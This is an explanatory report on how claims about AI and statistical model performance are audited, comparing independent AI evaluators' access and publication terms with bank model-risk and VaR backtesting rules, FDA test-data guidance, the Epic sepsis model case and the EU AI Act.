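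The bug was easy to miss. On two benchmarks, the new scoring program passed none of the label edits to the model, but a check of the older program would have found almost nothing wrong. Li and colleagues also introduced a new scoring error while fixing the old one, and noticed it only when they inspected individual results.

They then applied a six-point checklist to the ten combinations of model and benchmark, and none qualified as confirmed evidence. No combination could have passed, because two of the six checks were still only proposals, so the result doesn't show that the benchmarks are bad. This is also a single case study, so it can't show how common these errors are.

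An auditor can find a fault without knowing how much it affects the score. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) checked eight cybersecurity benchmarks for 15 kinds of fault. It recorded the presence of each fault separately from its effect on the score, and could estimate that effect only in some cases.

### Who controls the published report

Even a careful audit is of little use to outsiders if the company can suppress it. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), two people familiar with the talks said Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. A month earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control".

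Both companies have since announced terms for evaluators who work inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes its agreement with METR, and a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), gives further details. In November 2026, OpenAI set out its terms in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

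| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR researchers | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk staff, with company laptops and office space | An agreed scope for each evaluator |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto a report | Evaluators publish independently |
| Company's powers | It can remove information in narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture | It can remove confidential information and request delays |

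METR may also say publicly whether it considers Anthropic's redactions justified. Anthropic's terms with METR are therefore more specific than OpenAI's, but they don't apply to every evaluator. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) reports that Anthropic approves reports from new evaluators.

METR's first big report under this kind of access appeared on 5 November and concerned the speed of Anthropic's progress rather than a single test score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't be surprising.

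METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Readers know how much is missing only because METR had the right to tell them. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. It could redact anything non-public from this report, not just the narrow categories announced in October. This may be because the work began in August, before that announcement.

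METR's access to the private version of Anthropic's report was still useful. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic said in its public August report that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was consistent with that figure, but METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed one of Anthropic's early warning thresholds.

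Companies have reason to worry about leaks. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they got no sensitive information. But Reuters notes that a company's trade secrets can overlap with the evidence needed to judge a model's risks, so narrow redaction rules won't prevent every dispute.

### Who pays and who chooses

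Companies usually pay their own financial auditors, and there are practical arguments for doing the same in AI. The company making the claim bears the cost, and an audit can start without waiting for a new law or a donor. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years, an amount few donors could match.

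An auditor who needs the client's business next year has a reason to be lenient. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses deploy AI, which gives it another reason to stay on good terms with developers.

Financial auditors have long been paid by the companies they audit. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding large debts. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 let companies keep paying their auditors, but made an independent committee of the company's board responsible for hiring them and barred auditors from selling many other services to the same client. It also created a regulator, the Public Company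 Accounting Oversight Board, to inspect auditors' work. In its 2023 inspections, the regulator found that auditors had gathered too little evidence in 46% of the audits it reviewed. It picks many audits because they are risky, so the share among all audits is probably lower.

The best experimental evidence on auditor independence comes from pollution audits. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Some factories continued to choose and pay their own auditors. The others were given randomly assigned auditors, who were paid from a central fund and had some of their readings rechecked by someone else. The assigned auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and their factories then polluted less. Because these changes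 were made together, the experiment can't isolate the effect of the payment method.

A company that chooses its auditor can also avoid a strict one. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and an oversight body like the one for accountants.

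Refusing payment doesn't make an auditor fully independent. METR took no money from Anthropic for its November report, only free use of its models, and had raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August. Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR. The objection about access is more serious, because disclosure can't fix it. METR criticised Anthropic's wording in November, which is some evidence of independence, but it is only one case.

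### The December deadline

Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six US companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December 2026. The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that the companies signed in September.

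The companies have to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards for their internal controls are due, on 31 January 2027. Internal controls are a company's own procedures for managing risk. An auditor could confirm that they exist without recomputing any test scores, so hiring an auditor under the accord doesn't by itself make a company's performance claims more credible.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) considers it a deeper problem that AI companies don't make safety claims in a standard form that anyone could cleanly verify. Performance claims are easier to audit in this respect, as long as the company states the model version, data and metric.

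### What a public audit report should disclose

ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department, recommends that evaluators disclose as much as they safely can. Combined with the recommendations of Brundage and colleagues and METR's practice on redactions, its advice suggests that a report on the lender's claim should contain:

- the exact claim and the decisions it is meant to inform
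- the model version, its settings, the test data and the scoring method
- what the auditor checked and what it accepted on the lender's word
- the result with its margin of error, and any faults found
- who chose and paid the auditor, and any other ties between the two
- what the lender removed from the report, and whether the conclusions depend on it
- which changes to the model or its use would make the findings out of date

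If a language model graded the answers, the report should also identify that model, include the instructions it was given and state how many of its grades a person checked.

Auditors should keep some details out of the public version of their report, such as instructions for defeating a model's safeguards and test questions they want to use again. They can instead describe how they made and checked the questions, and give the full report to the company's board and, where appropriate, its regulator.

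## What do regulators of banks, medical devices and high-risk AI require?

Outside audits are mostly voluntary for companies that develop AI models. But banks and makers of medical devices have long had to show regulators that their models work, and the European Union is introducing similar requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk, including software that scores loan applicants. The lender with the 91% accurate default model would therefore face different rules depending on where it operated.

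### How banks review their own models

US bank regulators issued guidance on checking models in April 2011, usually known by the Federal Reserve's reference number, SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Both are about managing the risk that a bank loses money because a model is wrong or because somebody misuses it. The main safeguard is validation, which has three parts:

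- Conceptual soundness. Reviewers examine the model's design, assumptions and data.
- Outcomes analysis. They compare the model's output with what happened. If the lender's model gave 500 borrowers a 10% risk of default, about 50 of them should have defaulted.
- Ongoing monitoring. They check whether the model still works as customers, products and markets change.

A bank normally validates a model before first using it. If the business need is urgent, the bank can use the model before validating it, but the agencies recommend safeguards such as limiting the model's use or watching its results more closely.

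Reviewers also need enough standing in the bank to get a faulty model changed, and to delay its launch if the fault is serious. This is part of what the agencies call "effective challenge", along with the right expertise and enough independence to stay objective.

The guidance lists out-of-sample and out-of-time testing among the methods developers can use. An out-of-sample test uses held-out cases, while an out-of-time test uses cases from a different period, usually a later one. Suppose the lender built its model on loans from 2021 to 2023 and picked its 2,000 test loans at random from the same years. Its 91% would be only an out-of-sample result. Testing the model on loans from 2024 would show how well it performs when interest rates or the job market change. But the developers may already know how the 2024 loans turned out, so this test has the usual weaknesses of a backtest.

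### What changed in April 2026

The table compares the old and new US guidance with the British equivalent, *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23, 2023). The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, issued SS1/23.

| | US, SR 11-7 (2011) | US, SR 26-2 (2026) | UK, SS1/23 (effective May 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks it is mainly for | $1 billion or more in assets | Over $30 billion in assets | Banks allowed to calculate capital requirements with their own models |
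| Reviewers' independence | Detailed advice on reporting lines and pay | Enough to stay objective | Separate reporting lines from developers and model owners |
| Generative AI | No specific exclusion | Excluded | Covered like other models |

The US agencies say that SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards and that they won't criticise a bank for not following it. They can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The old guidance wasn't binding either, but Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) says banks spent heavily to comply with it. It adds that the industry and one of the agencies, in recent comments, have said people applied the guidance more rigidly than intended, especially at small banks.

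The agencies now say that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is, not on how the bank organises its departments. This is reasonable, because a separate validation department can approve everything it sees, while a capable colleague from the next team might find real faults. But rigour is harder for a regulator to check than a reporting line, because it requires reading the reviews and not just an organisation chart. A developer's colleague also has more reason to be lenient. Britain's PRA addresses this directly by saying that validators should have no stake in whether the bank approves a model.

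Because the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, it covers the lender if it predicts defaults with a conventional statistical model, but not if it gives the same applications to a language model, even though language models are harder to test. The agencies say that such systems are changing quickly and that banks should choose suitable controls themselves. *Model Risk Management* (2026), an announcement from the OCC, which regulates national banks, said the agencies would soon ask the public for information about banks' use of AI. That request was still at the planning stage in July, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models, the kind the lender uses.

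By contrast, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) applies its principles to all models, regardless of technology. It expects developers to set clear criteria for a model's quality, and banks to later monitor the model against thresholds based on those criteria. The documentation should be detailed enough for an independent expert to replicate the results. However, banks don't have to register their criteria with anyone outside the bank. They assess their own compliance at least once a year and report to their boards, but the PRA receives these assessments only if it asks for them.

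Many banks buy models from other companies, which may refuse to reveal the code or data. US and British regulators both expect the bank to check a purchased model anyway. Britain's PRA wants the bank to use its own outcomes for this, which matters because the accuracy a seller advertises was usually measured on somebody else's customers.

### A daily forecast that supervisors score

Banks that trade shares, bonds and currencies must hold capital, meaning their own funds that can absorb losses. Banks that use their own models to calculate how much they need must also keep what amounts to a prediction log.

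Each day, the model forecasts a loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of days. This is called the 99% value-at-risk (VaR). If the forecast is $5 million and the bank loses $6 million the next day, the bank records a breach. An accurate model should average 2.5 breaches in 250 trading days, about a year.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision writes international standards that countries put into their own laws. Its *Internal models approach* sorts backtesting results into three zones by the number of breaches, which are days when a bank's trading loss exceeded its model's estimate. Up to four breaches in 12 months is green, five to nine is amber (formerly yellow), and ten or more is red.

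If breaches are independent, the probability of exactly k breaches in 250 days is

P(k) = C(250, k) × qᵏ × (1 − q)²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

Here q is the true chance of a breach on any day, and C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. For an accurate model, q is 0.01, and the probabilities of zero to four breaches are 8.1%, 20.5%, 25.7%, 21.5% and 13.4%. These add up to 89.2%, so an accurate model falls outside the green zone 10.8% of the time.

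Suppose the model underestimates risk, and losses stay within its forecast on only 97% of days (q = 0.03). It still has four or fewer breaches 12.8% of the time. The next table is based on the probabilities in the committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*.

| Days on which losses stay within the forecast | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (accurate) | 89.2% | 10.8% | Under 0.1% |
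| 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

The committee uses three zones because no single pass mark would work well. Too many accurate models would fail with a limit of four breaches, and 78% of models with 97% coverage would pass with a limit of nine. In the amber zone, supervisors should encourage the bank to provide more information before they act.

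A year is too short to detect smaller errors reliably. A model with 98% coverage has twice as many breaches as it should, but it stays green 44% of the time. A longer log makes errors much easier to detect. An accurate model has an 80% chance of staying green in each of two years, while a model with 97% coverage has less than a 2% chance.

Breaches aren't independent, because a market crash can cause several in one week. This clustering makes both very good and very bad years more likely than the table shows. A bank could therefore have a few calm years with a poor model, or leave the green zone with a model that is accurate in the long run.

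### Rules that keep the log honest

The Basel standard fixes several of the problems that make private prediction logs unreliable. If a bank can't produce a forecast or a result for a day, that day counts as a breach, so losing an unfavorable record doesn't help the bank. The bank must also document and explain every breach.

A bank's actual profit or loss reflects trades made during the day, after the model produced its forecast. The committee therefore also requires banks to calculate a hypothetical result, the profit or loss they would have made if they had kept the previous evening's positions unchanged. Banks count the breaches under each definition separately and use the higher number. Both results exclude fees, because steady fee income could hide trading losses.

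US law requires a more detailed record. Under *Risk-Weighted Assets—Market Risk* (2013), in the eCFR (a continuously updated online version of US federal regulations), a national bank must divide its trading portfolio into parts. For each part, it must keep three figures for each of the last 500 business days: the forecast, the profit or loss, and the probability the model had given to a result at least that bad. The bank must make these figures available to the OCC within 60 days.

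The third figure is the most informative. If the model is accurate, these probabilities should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a supervisor can test the model on all 500 days instead of relying on a few breaches.

This rule also requires either validation by people independent of the model's developers and users or an independent review of the validation. A US bank must therefore by law arrange an independent check of its trading-risk model, while only unenforceable guidance covers the model it uses to decide on customers' loans.

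### What a bad score costs

In the United States, the number of breaches determines a multiplier. The capital requirement based on VaR is usually the average VaR over the last 60 business days times this multiplier. (The capital calculation uses potential losses over ten days, while the test uses daily forecasts.)

| Breaches in 250 days | Current US multiplier | Basel multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 3.00 | 1.50 |
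| 5 | 3.40 | 1.70 |
| 7 | 3.65 | 1.83 |
| 9 | 3.85 | 1.92 |
| 10 or more | 4.00 | 2.00 |

For example, a bank with an average VaR of $20 million needs $60 million in capital if it has up to four breaches, $68 million if it has five, and $80 million if it has ten. The multiplier also applies to a second requirement, calculated with prices from a period of financial stress. Basel's multipliers are lower because they are part of a newer method that measures risk differently, but ten breaches increase the requirement by a third under both methods.

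The size of the penalties has a statistical basis. Five breaches in 250 days suggest coverage of 98% instead of 99%. If trading results follow the bell curve, the loss at the 99% level is 2.326 standard deviations from the average and the loss at the 98% level is 2.054, a ratio of 1.13. Raising the multiplier by 13%, from 1.50 to 1.70, therefore turns a 98% forecast into a 99% one. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision acknowledges that extreme losses are more common in real markets than on the bell curve, and says it took this into account.

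The test only penalises forecasts that are too low. A bank could forecast an enormous loss every day and never have a breach, but its capital requirement would rise with its forecasts. The test also counts every breach equally, whether the loss is just above the forecast or ten times larger.

Under the Basel standard, individual trading desks must also pass two tests. A desk with more than 12 breaches of its 99% forecast in a year must switch to the standardised approach, a formula set by regulators. It must also switch if its risk model's profits and losses differ too much from those of the traders' own pricing systems. This second test makes it harder for a bank to calculate its capital with a simplified model that leaves out important risks.

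Most large jurisdictions haven't fully adopted these newer rules. The older US rule was still in force in August 2026, though the OCC's *Regulatory Capital* (2026) announced a proposal in March to replace it. Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026) explains that the standardised approach would become the default. Banks could use their own models only with approval for each trading desk. If many banks chose the default, fewer forecasts would affect capital requirements.

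The European Union has postponed the new trading rules twice, to 1 January 2027. In June 2026, the European Commission added three years of relief for banks whose requirements would rise, subject to scrutiny by the European Parliament and the Council (*Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules*). In a 2026 presentation, the consultancy iason expects Britain to introduce the standardised approach in 2027 and the rules for banks' own models in 2028.

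### Test data for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices, including software that reads scans, before companies may sell them. The manufacturer tests the software and submits the results. The FDA generally doesn't run the software itself, so its advice on test data is very important.

The current advice, as quoted by the law firm King & Spalding, is that manufacturers should never show the algorithm the test data during training, and that the test data should be independent of the data used for training and tuning. The test data should generally come from several hospitals or clinics that didn't supply the training data, and should represent the patients who will use the device. Software can learn the quirks of one hospital's scanner, and a test at the same hospital wouldn't reveal this.

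*FDA Would Like to Join You in the Sandbox*, a post by lawyers on FDA Law Blog, adds that manufacturers should lock the test data away from the developers and not clean it. Removing blurred scans or incomplete records would make the test easier than ordinary hospital work.

New patient data are expensive, so manufacturers want to use a test set more than once. The FDA's most detailed advice on this is in its 2022 guidance on software that marks suspicious areas on medical images, *Computer-Assisted Detection Devices Applied to Radiology Images and Radiology Device Data*. It prefers new cases for each test, but accepts reuse with precautions such as these:

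- draw the test cases at random from a larger collection that grows over time
- set a small limit on how often each case can be used
- keep the developers away from the data and tell them only summary results
- log each use of the data, including who used them, under what conditions and with what result

These precautions combine a sealed test set with a log of attempts. The FDA can ask for the log, but the manufacturer keeps it, and the guidance doesn't call for a trusted timestamp. So an unrecorded test would be hard to detect.

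### Changes planned in advance

A manufacturer that improves its software after approval may have to apply again. To avoid this, it can submit a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews with the original application. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the agency reissued in August 2025, describes how to write one. The recommendations are not binding, but a manufacturer can skip a new application only if it follows the plan the FDA authorised.

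Suppose a company sells software that detects collapsed lungs on X-rays and wants to support a new type of scanner later. Its plan would have three parts:

1. A description of the change, in this case retraining the software on images from the new scanner.
2. A protocol for collecting data, retraining and testing, including the pass mark. The company might require the new version to detect at least 90% of collapsed lungs and do no worse on images from older scanners.
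3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the change.

The company can release the new version without another application if it passes, but shouldn't release it if it fails. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the guidance also explains which changes still require a new application.

This is a form of preregistration in which the regulator holds a copy of the plan, so the manufacturer can't quietly lower the pass mark. The FDA usually doesn't review each new result before release, so it has to rely on the manufacturer's records, which it can inspect.

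### The Epic sepsis model

Some medical software reaches hospitals without this review. For example, hundreds of US hospitals used a model from Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, to warn doctors about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, although Epic had published little about how well the model worked.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would achieve 0.5. Epic's own documents reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but the researchers measured 0.63.

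At the alert level the hospital used, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis, or 67%. It also raised alerts in 6,971 stays, only 843 of which involved sepsis. Doctors would have had to examine about eight patients to find one with sepsis.

Epic objected that hospitals need to tune the model before using it. A different alert level would have changed the number of missed cases and false alarms, but not the AUC.

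Leakage probably explains part of the gap. One of the model's inputs was whether doctors had ordered antibiotics, so it could score well by recognising patients doctors were already treating. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined this using more than 77,000 hospital stays. On predictions made before doctors appeared to suspect sepsis, the model did about as well as chance.

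One hospital's result might not apply elsewhere. Lyons, Hofford and colleagues (2023) compared a sepsis prediction model's performance at nine hospitals in one network and found AUCs from 0.55 to 0.73. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis and sicker patients, where it is needed most.

Epic released a revised version in 2022 that changed the definition of sepsis and relied less on antibiotic orders. Epic also recommended that hospitals train the model on their own patients before using it. Local training makes an advertised national figure even less informative, because each hospital then uses a somewhat different model and has to test its own.

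The FDA authorised a different sepsis tool, Sepsis ImmunoScore, in April 2024. *FDA-Authorized AI/ML Tool for Sepsis Prediction* (Bhargava, López-Espina et al., 2024) reports a prospective study of the tool, which enrolled patients before their outcomes were known. The tool achieved an AUC of 0.85 on the 2,366 patients used to develop it and 0.81 on 698 patients at other hospitals. The small drop is encouraging, but some of the researchers worked for Prenosis, which makes the tool. Its AUC also isn't directly comparable with Epic's, because the tool was tested on patients whom doctors already suspected of having an infection.

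### High-risk AI in the European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers AI in many industries. Its high-risk category includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, select job applicants or control access to education, as well as safety components in products such as lifts. The lender's default model would count as high-risk if it assessed individuals.

The EU AI Act requires providers, the companies that put high-risk AI systems on the market, to test those systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", which resembles preregistration. The technical file must include the test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible, but an outsider would have to trust the provider about the date. The Act uses "validation data" for what developers call tuning data.

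The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no minimum. Providers must state the level of accuracy and the metric in the instructions for use. A lender's claim that its model is "91% accurate" would therefore have to appear there, where a customer or regulator could later compare it with the system's performance.

High-risk systems must also log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers and the organisations using the systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Six months is short for a lender, because many borrowers default only in their second year, and the forecasts could be deleted by then. Banks must keep the logs with their other regulatory records, which may be kept for longer. The Act doesn't require logs to include the eventual outcome or to be protected by hashes, so a system could comply without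 keeping a usable prediction log.

Before selling a system, the provider has to complete a conformity assessment, which checks it against these requirements. Who does this depends on the type of system:

| System | Who carries out the assessment |
|---|---|
| Credit scoring, hiring, education and most other listed uses | The provider itself |
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition | The provider if it fully applies official EU standards, otherwise an outside body approved by a national authority |
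| AI in products that already have EU safety rules | Whoever assesses the product under those rules, often an outside body |

For most listed uses, the company making the performance claim also certifies it. National authorities supervise the market afterwards. For banks, the authority is normally the financial supervisor. These authorities can demand the documentation and the training and test data, and under stricter conditions the source code. Fines for breaking these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a false declaration is risky even if nobody checks it beforehand.

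As with the FDA's change plans, providers of systems that keep learning can make changes without a new assessment if they described those changes in the original one.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for AI in regulated products, but the technical standards weren't ready. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. So there is no evidence yet on how carefully providers will assess their own systems.

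### Who holds the data, who tests and what the public sees

| | Banks' trading-risk models | Medical devices in the US | High-risk AI in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the data | The bank, which must give supervisors its daily records | The manufacturer, which sends the FDA its results | Providers and users, with access for authorities |
| Who tests | The bank, with an independent check of its work | The manufacturer, and the FDA reviews the evidence | Usually the provider, sometimes an outside body |
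| What the public sees | Summary risk figures | The FDA's decision and a summary of the evidence | An entry in an EU database, in most cases with the instructions for use |

The system for banks is the strictest of the three, mainly because markets produce an outcome every day, and a bank can't choose which days to include or know the results in advance. Supervisors can also raise a bank's capital requirement directly in response to a poor record. Hospitals and lenders wait longer for outcomes and often never learn them. For example, if doctors treat a patient because of an alert, nobody can be sure what would have happened without it.

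Medical regulation has the best rules for protecting a fixed test set, but they apply only to products that come under review, as the Epic case shows. The EU rules will cover far more kinds of system but require less outside testing for most of them.

All three systems give regulators much better access than they give the public. None would require the lender to publish the 2,000 individual predictions and outcomes behind its 91% figure.
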